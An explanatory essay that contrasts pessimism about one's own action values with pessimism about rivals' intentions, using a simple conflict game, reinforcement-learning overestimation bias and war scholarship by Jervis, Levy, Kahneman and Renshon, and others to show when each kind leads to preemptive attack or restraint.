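# Pessimism about one's own action values and pessimism about other agents' intentions

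## What are the two kinds of pessimism?

In the study of decisions, pessimism means giving bad possibilities more weight than the evidence alone would give them. An agent in a conflict can be pessimistic about the value of its own actions or about other agents' intentions. Suppose that two commanders face each other across a border. The first doubts his plan of attack because his troops have never fought on that ground and the maps may be wrong, so he expects less from the plan than his staff's best estimate. The second is confident in her own plan but doubts that her neighbour will stay on his side, so she prepares as if he were going to attack. Both are being careful, but his pessimism gives him a reason not to attack, while hers may give her a reason to attack first.

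Scholars of war have used a version of this distinction for decades. It has come up again in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, because several of its methods are designed to be pessimistic.

*Own-value pessimism* means estimating the payoff of one's own actions below the best guess, especially where evidence is limited. The penalty that such an agent subtracts from its estimated payoff from attacking is b. *Opponent pessimism* means giving the other agent's most harmful behaviour more weight than the evidence supports, and g is that extra weight. *Preemption* means attacking first because one expects an attack.

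Both definitions need a baseline, because a commander who expects his attack to fail is not a pessimist if he has good evidence that it will. In *Hawkish Biases*, an essay on psychology and international conflict, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) use the opinion of a knowledgeable but uninvolved observer as the baseline, and call a judgement biased if its errors fall more often in one direction than the other. Hindsight is a poor substitute for this baseline. The political scientist Jervis (1988) points out in *War and Misperception* that a belief can be judged by what later turned out to be true or by how reasonable it was given the information available at the time, and that the two tests often disagree. For example, a statesman who puts the chance of an attack at 90 percent may have been right about the odds even if no attack comes.

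### The conflict game

A small game puts the two kinds of pessimism on the same scale. Two sides each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold or to attack. My payoffs are these, and the other side faces the same numbers with the roles exchanged:

| | The other holds | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **I hold** | 3 | −4 |
| **I attack** | 2 | −1 |

Both sides do best if neither attacks. A side that attacks alone gains something, but less than it would from peace. If both attack, both do badly, but a side that holds while the other attacks does much worse.

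Let q be the probability that the other side attacks. Holding earns 3 with probability 1 − q and −4 with probability q:

3(1 − q) − 4q = 3 − 7q

Attacking earns 2 with probability 1 − q and −1 with probability q:

2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q

Attacking is worth more than holding when 2 − 3q > 3 − 7q, which means q > 1/4. An agent with neither kind of pessimism maximizes its expected payoff, so it attacks only if q exceeds 1/4. At q = 0.1, holding is worth 2.3 and attacking 1.7, so the agent holds. At q = 0.4, holding is worth 0.2 and attacking 0.8, so the agent attacks even though it thinks the other side will probably hold.

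The threshold is low because holding against a rival who attacks loses the agent 3 points (−4 instead of −1), while attacking a rival who would have held loses it only 1 (2 instead of 3). A penalty b on attacking raises the threshold, whereas an extra weight g leaves it at 1/4 and raises the value of q that the agent acts on.

Payoffs with this structure make a crisis unstable. Jervis contrasts them with the game of chicken, in which any outcome, including surrender, is better than war. A side that was certain the other would attack would give way in chicken, but in the conflict game it would attack, because attacking yields −1 and holding back yields −4. Jervis describes the same switch for nuclear powers, whose leaders prefer peace as long as they think it can last. Once they think war is inevitable, they are choosing between striking first and being struck first.

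The figure of 1/4 applies only to these payoffs. Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at no more than 50 percent (Jervis thinks he meant armed conflict of any sort, not nuclear war). In the conflict game, odds near 50 percent would be ample reason to attack, but they would not be between nuclear powers, because even a one-sided attack may end far worse than peace.

### What the other side will do and what it wants

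q is a forecast of what my rival will do, and I can reach the same forecast from different beliefs about its motives. Suppose I put q at 0.4. I may think that my rival has the same payoffs as I do and prefers peace, but may attack because it puts the chance of my attacking above 1/4. Or I may think there is a good chance that my rival wants conquest, so that a lone attack is worth 4 to it instead of 2. Such a rival attacks whatever it expects from me, because attacking gets it 4 instead of 3 if I don't attack, and −1 instead of −4 if I do.

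My best reply this time is the same against either rival, but what I could do about the danger is quite different. If I can show the frightened rival that I will hold, it no longer has a reason to attack. The same proof would not deter the conqueror, who would welcome it.

Jervis distinguishes a state's predispositions, meaning its motives and goals, from the situation it faces. When another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, he writes, decision-makers usually conclude that they misread its motives rather than its situation. His example is the Korean War. American leaders believed that China had no reason to be alarmed by United States troops moving toward the Yalu River, on its border, so when China intervened, they could explain it only by unremitting hostility.

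People tend to explain other people's behavior by character and give too little weight to circumstances, a habit psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. In an early experiment that Kahneman and Renshon describe, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and then guessed what the writers really thought. Telling participants that the writers had no choice about which side to argue made only a minor difference to the guesses.

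Opponent pessimism, as defined here, is about the rival's conduct. It can come from distrust of the rival's motives, but an agent can also overestimate q without that distrust, for instance by overestimating how frightened the rival is.

### Learning the values

So far the agent has known its payoffs, but in reinforcement learning it has to estimate them. In each *state*, or situation, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. An *action value*, or Q-value, is the total reward the agent expects after taking an action in a state and then following its policy. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) explains that the higher the value, the better it is to take that action in that state.

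The conflict game has one state and one step, so its action values are the two formulas above, 3 − 7q for holding and 2 − 3q for attacking. Both depend on q, so an agent's estimate of its own action's value includes a guess about the other side, even if the agent doesn't represent the other side as an agent.

Modeling longer conflicts requires a *Markov game*, a game of many steps in which the rewards and the next state depend on all the agents' actions. For example, two countries might decide every year whether to arm, patrol or attack, and start each year with the forces and borders left from the year before.

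Most reinforcement learning uses trial and error, which is a poor way to learn about wars. *Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour, with no new trials. The policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the record is the *behaviour policy*, and *coverage* is how well the record includes the states and actions that a new policy would lead to. For example, the record of fifty peaceful years on a border has good coverage of holding but almost no coverage of attacking.

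Designers have a statistical reason for adding pessimism. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the agent picks the higher one, which is +1 three times out of four. On average, it therefore expects 0.5 from a choice that is worth 0. With five such actions, it expects about 0.94. This is the overestimation bias of *Q-learning*, a standard method that updates each action value using the highest estimated value in the next state. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) attributes the bias to "the selection of a maximal value to estimate the expected maximal value".

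*A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) proves that errors that initially average zero still turn into overestimates, and notes that the overestimates can grow each time an update takes the maximum again. Overestimation also affects which actions the agent chooses. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) reruns a textbook example in which going left is a mistake. Averaged over 100,000 runs, Q-learning overrated going left at first, and after 500 episodes it still went left nearly twice as often as it should have.

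One remedy is to bias the estimates downward on purpose. Maxmin Q-learning keeps several estimates of every action value and uses the lowest. If the agent above has two independent estimates of each action and takes the lower before comparing the actions, its average expectation falls from 0.5 to −0.125, which is a slight underestimate. This kind of pessimism is a correction whose strength the designer can set. Designers have other remedies too. *Factors of Influence* reports more accurate values than several rival methods after tuning the learning rate and the discount factor and smoothing the rewards.

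Offline learning makes the problem worse. An agent that can act will eventually try the action it overrates and get less reward than it expected, but an agent with only a fixed record never discovers the error. Conservative offline methods therefore lower the estimated values of actions that the record supports poorly. In the border example, they lower the value of attacking by a penalty b, which is own-value pessimism.

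### The same distinction in the study of war

In political science, Levy (1983) made a similar division in *Misperception and the Causes of War*. He separated misperceptions of capabilities from misperceptions of intentions, for both adversaries and third states, and argued that they lead to war by different routes, including military overconfidence, failed coercion or appeasement, arms races and conflict spirals, preemptive strikes, and failure to prepare or to deter.

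Levy's categories match the two kinds of pessimism only roughly. He treats military strength as relative, so underrating oneself and overrating the enemy are the same error. Doubting one's own attack is then a misjudgement of capabilities, and expecting the worst from the other side is usually a misjudgement of intentions. But a state that underrates its own strength should expect to do badly when it defends as well as when it attacks. In the conflict game, it would lower its estimate of the −4 payoff for holding under attack as well as the 2 and −1 payoffs for attacking, and the lower payoff for holding under attack would make holding less attractive. Van Evera's *What Were They Thinking?*, a set of lecture notes on the causes of war, lists both false optimism about winning a war and false pessimism about one's ability to defend oneself as dangerous errors. The penalty b is narrower than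 a general loss of confidence, and it tends to produce restraint because it applies only to attacking.

Levy also criticised an earlier game-theoretic study for claiming to isolate misperceived intentions. He argued that a payoff table shows only outcomes, and that capabilities and intentions jointly determine how good each outcome is. This applies to the table above, where the 2 for a lone attack depends both on how likely the attack is to succeed and on how much the attacker wants what it would win. The conflict game distinguishes between the payoff I expect from my own attack and what I expect the other side to do, but it can't show why I expect either.

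Jervis concludes that wars are especially likely when a state "simultaneously underestimates an adversary's strength and exaggerates its hostility". He also thinks military optimism is most dangerous when combined with pessimism about diplomacy, because a country that believes it can win now, sees little chance of a settlement and expects to be weaker later has a strong reason to attack. These beliefs are logically independent, but he suspects that they are linked in leaders' minds. A leader who has given up on diplomacy may talk himself into believing in a quick victory, because he would otherwise see no way out. If so, distrust of the other side reduces leaders' doubts about their own attack, and b and g do not vary independently among human leaders.

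Doubt about victory does not guarantee peace either. In 1904 Japan's army thought it had an even chance of beating Russia, and its navy expected to lose half its forces. Japan attacked anyway, because its military position was getting worse and it hoped to gain influence over its neighbours. Levy cites a count showing that states that started interstate wars since 1816 lost 30 to 35 percent of them. Some of those states were surely overconfident, but Jervis argues that a state can knowingly take bad odds if it thinks the alternative is worse.

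It is less certain how far this shows that misperception causes war. Jervis presents his conclusions as tentative, and notes that scholars study conflict much more than peace, so nobody knows whether peaceful neighbours see each other any more accurately. Levy has a similar reservation about preemptive strikes. Leaders who exaggerate the enemy's hostility may well strike first, but whatever caused the crisis may have caused both the exaggeration and the strike.

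Kahneman and Renshon list seven biases that psychologists had documented in the laboratory, mostly in settings unrelated to conflict, and observe that nearly all of them favour hawks over doves. Some concern bargaining, such as the tendency to value a proposal less because an adversary made it, and three bear directly on the two kinds of pessimism.

Positive illusions are the reverse of own-value pessimism. Entrepreneurs typically put their chance of success at 80 percent or more, although only about a third of small businesses succeed. In a simulated war game, players were generally too optimistic about how they would do, and those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident, though the effect was statistically significant only among men. The fundamental attribution error leads people to see the other side as more hostile. The error reverses when an enemy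 behaves well, because people then attribute the behavior to circumstances and don't trust the enemy any more than before.

Pseudo-certainty, the remaining one, is the habit of treating a result as certain when it is certain only if some earlier event happens. In the conflict game, attacking first saves 3 points for certain if the other side attacks. At q = 0.1, that saving is worth only 0.3 on average, against an average loss of 0.9 from attacking a rival who would have held. An agent that ignores the condition acts as though q were 1. Kahneman and Renshon see this in the Israeli argument against returning the Sinai to Egypt. The territory would certainly help in a war, but they think the hawks gave too little thought to whether returning it would make a war less likely. They take the decades of peace that followed as strong evidence that the hawks were wrong, though elsewhere in the essay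 they warn against this kind of judgement in hindsight.

They found "no deep reason" for the overall pattern, and they deny that it can predict what leaders will do. It is also unclear how well findings about ordinary people apply to officials. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, reports that earlier researchers disagreed on this point. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) used three large experiments to test whether making decisions in groups protects against such biases. Co-author Carly Wayne told Harvard Gazette that groups may be just as likely as individuals to move policy in a hawkish direction (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022). The biases named in the paper's abstract concern suspicion of others and risk-taking to avoid losses, so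 the experiments provide less evidence about overconfidence.

If the list is roughly right, people tend to be confident in themselves and distrustful of others, while a learning agent with a penalty on attacking starts out doubting itself. The table shows the four combinations for the conflict game. "Confident" means the agent values its own payoffs at or above the best guess, and "trusting" means it puts q well below 1/4.

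| | Trusting of the other side | Distrustful of the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident about its own attack** | Holds, since peace pays 3 and a lone attack 2. Attacks only if overconfidence lifts its estimate for the lone attack above what it expects from peace. | Attacks once its estimate of q passes 1/4, or sooner if it overrates the attack. Jervis thinks war especially likely here, and the biases in Kahneman and Renshon push this way. |
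| **Doubtful about its own attack** | Holds, and has two reasons to. Loses 4 if the other side attacks after all. | Distrust favours attacking and doubt favours holding, so the choice depends on the sizes of b and g. Japan in 1904 was close to this position, and attacked. |

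## How does each kind change one agent's decision to strike first?

When an agent's doubt about its own action values and its distrust of the other agent's intentions favour different choices, its decision depends on how strong each one is. The simplest way to compare them is to hold the other agent's behaviour fixed. Suppose the other agent attacks with probability q, whatever the first agent believes about it.

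A penalty b on attacking lowers the value of an attack from 2 − 3q to 2 − 3q − b and leaves holding at 3 − 7q. I attack only if

2 − 3q − b > 3 − 7q, which means q > (1 + b)/4

Each point of penalty therefore raises the threshold by a quarter. With b = 1, I attack only if I think the other side is more likely to attack than to hold.

For opponent pessimism, suppose I put weight g on the other side's most harmful behaviour and the remaining 1 − g on my honest estimate. Its most harmful behaviour is to attack, since that costs me 7 points if I hold and 3 if I attack. The probability I act on is then

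g + (1 − g)q = q + g(1 − q)

The added amount, g(1 − q), is largest when the evidence is most reassuring. A weight of 0.2 adds 0.02 to a belief of 0.9 but 0.18 to a belief of 0.1. An agent with q = 0, which has no evidence of danger, will attack once g passes 1/4.

When q = 0.1, an agent without pessimism holds. With g = 0.2, the belief rises to 0.28, just over the threshold, and the agent attacks. The margin is small enough that any penalty above 0.12 stops the attack. The table gives the same calculation for other weights.

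| Weight g | Belief acted on | Value of holding | Value of attacking | Penalty b that cancels the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.70 | none needed |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 1.04 | 1.16 | above 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.85 | 0.35 | above 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −4.00 | −1.00 | above 3.00 |

The last row is *maximin*, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is best. The worst outcome is −4 for holding and −1 for attacking, so a maximin agent attacks, however peaceful the other side has been. A penalty of 3 on attacking makes the agent indifferent, and a larger penalty makes it hold.

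At q = 0.1, each increase of 0.1 in g requires an increase of 0.36 in b to cancel it. A designer or a general staff could in principle make the two kinds of pessimism cancel out, but only if they knew q and the payoffs, and an agent that knew those well would have little reason to be pessimistic.

Each kind of pessimism leads to a different mistake, judged by the honest estimate. At q = 0.1, the distrustful agent attacks even though holding is worth 2.3 and attacking 1.7, so it gets 0.6 less on average than it would by holding. At q = 0.4, an agent with b = 1 holds even though attacking is worth 0.8 and holding 0.2, so it also gets 0.6 less on average than it could have. A penalty on attacking makes an agent more peaceful, but the agent does worse when the danger is real.

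### Only the difference between the penalties matters

So far the penalty has applied only to attacking, but an agent can also doubt its estimate of what holding will earn. Let k be a penalty on holding. The agent then attacks if

2 − 3q − b > 3 − 7q − k, which means q > (1 + b − k)/4

The threshold depends only on b − k, so an agent that subtracts 5 points from both actions expects lower payoffs but makes the same choice as an agent that subtracts nothing. If the penalty on holding (k) is larger than the penalty on attacking (b), the threshold falls below 1/4, and own-value pessimism makes an attack more likely. At q = 0.1, the agent attacks if k exceeds b by more than 0.6. If k exceeds b by more than 1, the agent attacks even when it is sure that the other side will hold.

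Suppose a state doubts its strength in general and lowers the value of every outcome that involves fighting by one point. A lone attack is then worth 1 instead of 2, a war in which both attack is worth −2, and holding under attack is worth −5. The state's threshold rises from 1/4 to 2/5. General doubt still favours restraint in this game because attacking always leads to fighting, while holding leads to it only some of the time. The effect is smaller than if the state had applied the one-point penalty to attacking but not to holding, which would have raised the threshold to 1/2.

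Doubt about defence alone works the other way and, like distrust of the other agent, pushes me towards striking first. If I think that holding under attack would lose me 8 points instead of 4, my threshold falls from 1/4 to 1/8. At q = 0.1 I still hold, but a g of about 0.03 is now enough to make me strike, down from 0.17.

### False pessimism and preventive war

A state that exaggerates the advantage of moving first can fall into the false pessimism about its own defence that Van Evera warns of. In the conflict game that advantage is 3 points, the gap between −4 and −1. If I would really lose only 2 points by holding under attack, the correct threshold would be 1/2, and believing I would lose 4 would halve it to 1/4. In the lecture notes *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera says that real first-move advantages are very rare but that states often perceive large ones.

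A state can also be too pessimistic about what peace will bring. *Preventive war* means fighting now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In *Preventive War*, Levy distinguishes it from preemption by motive. A state that preempts expects an imminent attack and would rather have no war, while a state acting preventively wants a war soon because it fears that waiting will lead to a worse war or years of declining bargaining power.

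In the conflict game, a high q leads to preemption, whereas a low value for peace leads to prevention. The payoff of 3 for mutual restraint has to cover everything that follows from it, including the years in which the rival grows. If I expect to decline, I may value peace today at only 1.5. A lone attack is worth 2, so I would attack even with proof that the other side has no plan to attack this year (q = 0).

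Pessimism about waiting is pessimism about the value of my own action, but it may rest on distrust of the other agent. Levy argues that a state has a stronger motive for preventive war when it expects its rival to use its new strength to make war or demand concessions. Israeli leaders, for example, worried more about Egypt's purchase of Czech arms in 1955 because they believed a second round of war was inevitable. On its own, their estimate of the value of waiting would look like own-value pessimism, but much of that pessimism came from a forecast of what Egypt would do.

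Jervis thinks states are much more likely to go to war because they expect bad outcomes if they don't fight than because they want what victory would bring. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and voters punish a government more readily for losing what the country has than for failing to expand. His examples include Austria and Germany in 1914, which both believed that events were moving against them. Levy adds that German military leaders were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come but feared that by 1917 they might not be able to beat Russia and France together.

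Japan in 1941 is a harder case for the conflict game to represent. Its leaders overestimated their chances because they thought the United States would accept a limited war and lose it. But Jervis argues that they didn't need to expect victory in order to attack. Avoiding war meant giving up domination of China, which they equated with giving up national survival. This pessimism is hard to call *false*, since it depended on what they valued as much as on what they predicted.

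Doubt about the attack still matters for a state that fears the future. Levy says the preventive motive weakens as the state expects heavier losses and a lower chance of winning if it fights now, and quotes Bismarck's remark that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death." A limited strike, such as Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, raises a similar doubt, because the gain may be too brief to justify the risk if the rival can rebuild within a few years. In the game, these doubts are part of b, and fear of decline is part of k.

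In 1936, Britain and France had doubts about fighting and hoped for peace, and they decided against a preventive war when Germany moved troops into the Rhineland. Levy cites research attributing this partly to fear that even a successful war would divide their publics and leave Europe unstable. He also cites work finding that Britain expected Germany's advantage to be temporary. Jervis thinks that if the two countries had understood Hitler, they would have fought much earlier and might have won quickly. If Jervis is right, more pessimism about holding back would have led to an earlier and perhaps much less terrible war.

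It is uncertain how often false pessimism causes wars. Van Evera writes in his notes that windows of opportunity and vulnerability, periods in which a state must strike or lose its chance, are often perceived but rarely real. However, the notes are an outline, and he lists cases without arguing for them. Levy can't think of a war for which the preventive motive alone was sufficient. Van Evera also points out that the opposite error can keep the peace, because an insecure state that doesn't know it is insecure may not start a war it otherwise would.

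### Overconfidence in a wargame

A negative b means the agent is overconfident about attacking. An agent that overrates its attack by more than 0.6 will attack a rival that is probably peaceful (q = 0.1), and one that overrates it by more than 1 will attack a rival it knows to be peaceful (q = 0). If this arithmetic applies to people at all, those who attack without provocation should be unusually confident.

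Johnson, McDermott and colleagues found this pattern in a wargame in 2006. Kahneman and Renshon describe the design in a passage reprinted by Econlib. The players came from the Cambridge, Massachusetts, area, and not all were students. Before playing, each player ranked themselves against the others. In each of six rounds, they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, and they divided their country's fictional wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash. Players could win with several different strategies, and the experimenters paid them and told them to expect a bonus for winning.

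The players ranked themselves before the first round, so the attackers' overconfidence can't have come from a successful attack. A negative b would produce this link between overconfidence and attacking, but the experimenters measured confidence instead of assigning it, so a competitive temperament could have made someone both boast and attack. The players also risked only a bonus payment, so they had far less to lose from a failed attack than a government would.

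The ranking is also an imperfect measure of b. It compares the player with the others, so a player could rank high by overrating himself or by underrating them. It also covers the whole game, including negotiating and building up wealth, whereas by the rule about differences only extra confidence in attacking should encourage an attack. A player who was too sure of his defences would have a reason to hold. The Econlib reviewer similarly complains that Kahneman and Renshon should have asked whether each bias could also favour doves. The experiment studied people who were already overconfident, so it is only indirect evidence that adding doubt would have made them more peaceful.

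### When pessimists fight and optimists settle

In a passage that Econlib reprints, Kahneman and Renshon write that, apart from rare wars fought for honour or ideology, wars generally occur when each side thinks it will probably win, or at least when the two sides' estimates of their chances add up to more than 100 percent. If they are right, a loss of confidence on both sides would fairly dependably lead to peace.

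Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, show that it need not be. In their model, either of two states can start a war, and if neither does, each gets a settlement worth 1/2. Victory is worth 1 and defeat 0, but fighting lowers each side's payoff whether it wins or loses. A state knows its own strength but not its rival's. Fey and Ramsay call a state an optimist if, on its own information alone, it expects more from war than from the settlement, and a pessimist otherwise. These are unbiased forecasts, so a pessimist in their sense may have neither b nor g.

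In one of their examples, each state is equally likely to be of type A, B or C. Type C has a weakness that A and B can exploit, so either of them beats it 65 percent of the time. All other pairings are even. Averaged over possible rivals, A and B each win 55 percent of the time and C wins 40 percent. If war reduces each state's payoff by 0.1, it is worth 0.45 to A and B and 0.3 to C. All three types expect more from the settlement than from war, so they are all pessimists.

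There is still an equilibrium in which types A and B start wars and only type C doesn't, meaning that neither state can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose that I am an A and my rival follows this pattern. If it is an A or a B, it will start a war whatever I do. My choice matters only if it is a C, and war against a C is worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 to me, which is more than the settlement. So I attack, although I expected to do worse from war than from peace. There is peace only if both states are Cs, so the probability of war is 8/9. That includes wars between an A and a C, whose estimates of their own chances of victory add up to only 95 percent.

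The same reasoning can keep an optimist from attacking. Another of Fey and Ramsay's examples involves a new weapon, such as poison gas. Type A can attack with it, type B has gas masks but no gas, and type C has neither. A beats C 90 percent of the time, B beats A 70 percent of the time, and the other pairings are even. If war costs 0.05, it is worth about 0.52 to both A and B, so both are optimists. In the only equilibrium, A attacks and B doesn't. B is optimistic only because of its good prospects against A, but A attacks whatever B does, so B's decision matters only when its rival is a B or a C. Those fights are even, and war is then worth 0.45 to B. Two Bs therefore stay at peace, although both entered the crisis expecting to gain from war.

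Fey and Ramsay prove two general results. The first is that every equilibrium without randomised strategies has some chance of war if and only if at least one type of one state is optimistic. Confidence therefore still plays an important role, because a peaceful equilibrium exists if no type is optimistic. The first example has such an equilibrium. If no type ever attacks, I learn nothing about my rival's weakness from its restraint, and war is worth only 0.45 to me. The second result is that whenever wars occur in an equilibrium without randomised strategies, some of them occur without mutual optimism, even if leaders ignore certain kinds of bad news.

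Fey and Ramsay had earlier studied wars that begin only if both sides prefer fighting to a settlement, in *Mutual Optimism and War*. In that setting, the other side's willingness to fight is evidence that a state has misjudged its odds, so mutual optimism can't produce a war between rational states. In the 2019 model, the other side's willingness to settle carries information instead.

This reasoning is weaker in the conflict game. In Fey and Ramsay's examples, a war is worth the same whoever starts it, so I can ignore the cases in which my rival attacks. In the conflict game, my choice matters most in those cases, because attacking saves me 3 points if the other side attacks and loses me 1 if it doesn't. Their settlement also doesn't depend on how the two sides behave in the crisis, so a confident state can't hold out for better terms. In both settings, though, an agent's general estimate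 of its chances can differ from the estimate it should act on. In the first example, a penalty of more than 0.05 would still stop the type A attacker, but only if it were subtracted from the 0.55 that A expects against a C, rather than from A's general estimate, which was already pessimistic.

### Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The effects of b and g also depend on the payoffs. In *Chicken*, two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses face, but both do worst if neither swerves. Swerving corresponds to holding. If I earn 3 when both hold, 5 when I alone attack, −1 when I alone hold and −6 when both attack, then holding is worth 3 − 4q and attacking is worth 5 − 11q. I therefore attack only if I think the other side is likely enough to give way, which here means q is below 2/7, or about 0.29.

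Both kinds of pessimism now favour holding. A penalty b lowers the limit to (2 − b)/7, and distrust raises the belief that is compared with that limit. At q = 0.1, an agent without pessimism attacks, since attacking is worth 3.9 and holding 2.6. The weight g = 0.2, which started an attack in the conflict game, again raises the belief to 0.28, but here it reduces the value of attacking to 1.92, barely above the 1.88 for holding. A penalty of more than 0.04 or a slightly larger g then makes the agent hold. A maximin agent always holds, because its worst payoff is −1 if it holds and −6 if it attacks.

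Jervis says that the most obvious danger in Chicken is the mistaken belief that the other side will retreat. In the summer of 1939, for example, Hitler doubted that Britain would fight, though Jervis thinks that war would have come even without this mistake. Van Evera counts two errors as false optimism. One is underestimating an enemy's will, which here means putting q too low. The other is overestimating one's own relative strength, which here means overvaluing one's own attack. A state can correct one of these errors and still make the other.

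In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each of two suspects does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Let the payoffs be 3, 5, −1 and 0 in the same order. Holding is worth 3 − 4q and attacking is worth 5 − 5q, so attacking is better by 2 − q. The difference is 2 against a rival certain to hold and 1 against a rival certain to attack. Attacking is better at every value of q, so distrust alone never changes the agent's choice.

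| | Conflict game | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value of attacking minus value of holding** | 4q − 1 | 2 − 7q | 2 − q |
| **An agent without pessimism attacks** | if q > 1/4 | if q < 2/7 | always |
| **Effect of a penalty b on attacking** | toward holding | toward holding | toward holding, but changes the choice only above 2 − q |
| **Effect of a weight g on the other side attacking** | toward attacking | toward holding | none on its own |

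Distrust favors attacking when the gain from attacking rather than holding is larger against a rival who attacks than against one who holds. In the conflict game these gains are 3 and −1, so attacking looks better the more the agent expects an attack. They are −5 and 2 in Chicken and 1 and 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so distrust makes attacking look relatively worse in both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both gains are positive, so distrust changes the decision only if there is also a penalty on attacking. With a penalty of b = 1.8 and a probability q = 0.1 that the rival attacks, the agent still attacks, because attacking leads by 1.9 before the penalty. Adding distrust of g = 0.2 cuts that lead to 1.72, which is less than the penalty, so the agent holds.

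An agent's doubts can also change which of these games it thinks it is playing. Suppose a state in Chicken comes to believe that giving way would destroy it, and so lowers its payoff for holding alone from −1 to −7. Holding is then worth 3 − 10q, attacking is still worth 5 − 11q, and the difference is 2 − q, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The state attacks at every value of q, even when it is certain that the other side will fight. In 1941, Japan's leaders had come close to believing that giving way to the United States over China would destroy their country.

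## What happens when both sides expect the worst of each other?

So far q has been a fixed number. In a crisis, however, the other side's decision depends on what it expects me to do. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling analysed the idea that fear compounds in this situation. I may fear an attack because I think you fear one, and you may fear one because you think I do. Schelling described a "multiplier" effect that turns a small initial probability of attack into a larger one. He wanted to know whether two rational players who understood their situation could still be caught in it.

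*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) retells Schelling's story of a homeowner who confronts a burglar. Both have guns, and each is tempted to shoot first. The homeowner may not want to kill anyone, and may believe the burglar doesn't either, but still worry that the burglar will shoot out of fear.

### How a few aggressors can unravel peace

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that rational players can fall into this trap. In its model, two governments simultaneously decide whether to acquire new weapons. Almost every government would most like neither side to arm, but would rather arm than be the only one without new weapons. Governments differ in how much they favour arming, for reasons such as prestige, domestic politics and cost, and each knows only its own preference. A very few are committed aggressors, which arm whatever they expect the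 other side to do.

The conflict game has the same structure, with attacking in place of arming. Attacking is worth 4q − 1 more than holding. To let agents differ, I subtract a private reluctance t, so an agent gains 4q − 1 − t from attacking. Suppose t is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1.1 and 0.9. The agent in the earlier examples had t = 0, and an agent with a negative t is more eager to attack than that agent.

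Agents with t below −1 gain from attacking even if q = 0. They make up 5 percent of the population (0.1 out of a range of 2). The other 95 percent would hold if they could be sure that the other side would hold too, but they know that there is a 5 percent chance of facing a committed aggressor. At q = 0.05, an agent gains −0.8 − t from attacking, so everyone with t below −0.8 attacks. That is 15 percent of the population. In general, if agents expect a share q to attack, the share that wants to attack is

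(4q − 1 + 1.1)/2 = 2q + 0.05

If agents expect 15 percent to attack, 35 percent will. Expecting 35 percent leads 75 percent to attack, and expecting 75 percent leads everyone to attack. The share that attacks, 2q + 0.05, is always larger than the expected share, q, so the process can't stop before it reaches 100 percent. In the only equilibrium, both sides attack, although 95 percent of agents would have preferred mutual peace.

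These steps are a chain of reasoning, so the cascade can happen before anyone moves a soldier. It also involves no opponent pessimism, because everyone expects an attack and everyone does attack. The fact that two countries expect the worst of each other therefore doesn't by itself show that either is exaggerating the danger. Baliga and Sjöström contrast their model, in which the actors understand the spiral perfectly, with Jervis's argument that arms races spiral partly because the actors don't understand what is happening.

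The cascade happens only if each group of attackers is large enough to frighten the next most aggressive group. Suppose instead that 5 percent of agents are committed aggressors and all the others have t = 0. The others attack only if q exceeds 1/4, and q is 0.05, so they don't attack. Baliga and Sjöström make the same point about an earlier model by Kydd, in which states are either greedy or interested only in security. If greedy states are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström's own result requires enough uncertainty about the other side's payoffs to include levels of aggressiveness between those of the committed aggressors and everyone else.

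A cascade can also stop partway if some agents are very reluctant to attack. If t ranges evenly from −1.25 to 3.75, 5 percent still always attack, but 15 percent would hold even if they were certain of being attacked. The share that wants to attack is then 0.8q + 0.05. It rises from 5 percent to 9 and then 12, and levels off at 25 percent, so the fear of aggressors still multiplies the number of attackers by five.

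### Adding the two kinds of pessimism

If every agent in the original population has a penalty b = 0.2 on attacking, the gain from attacking a rival who is certain to hold becomes −1.2 − t. This is −0.1 even for the most aggressive agent, who has t = −1.1. No agent attacks unconditionally any more, so nothing starts the cascade, and peace is an equilibrium.

With opponent pessimism of g = 0.05 added, an agent that expects no attacks acts as though q were 0.05. This raises its gain from attacking by 0.2, which exactly cancels the penalty. The same 5 percent still attack, and the others respond.

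| Share attacking at each step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No pessimism** | 5% | 15% | 35% | 75% | 100% |
| **b = 0.2** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **b = 0.2 and g = 0.05** | 5% | 14.5% | 33% | 67% | 100% |

These are small amounts of pessimism. For a lone agent with t = 0, a penalty of 0.2 raises the threshold for attacking only from 0.25 to 0.3, and a g of 0.05 would not make it attack a rival it believed to be peaceful. The same amounts matter more in a population because they only have to change what the few most aggressive agents do, and everyone else reacts to those agents. Peace is an equilibrium here only if b is at least 0.1 + 4g, so each 0.01 increase in g raises the minimum b by 0.04.

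A penalty large enough to prevent a cascade may be far too small to stop one once it has started. With b = 0.2, peace lasts as long as agents expect it to. If they come to expect that 6 percent will attack, then 7 percent want to attack, then 9, then 13, and eventually everyone does. The penalty would have to exceed 2.1 to rule out that result regardless of what agents expected.

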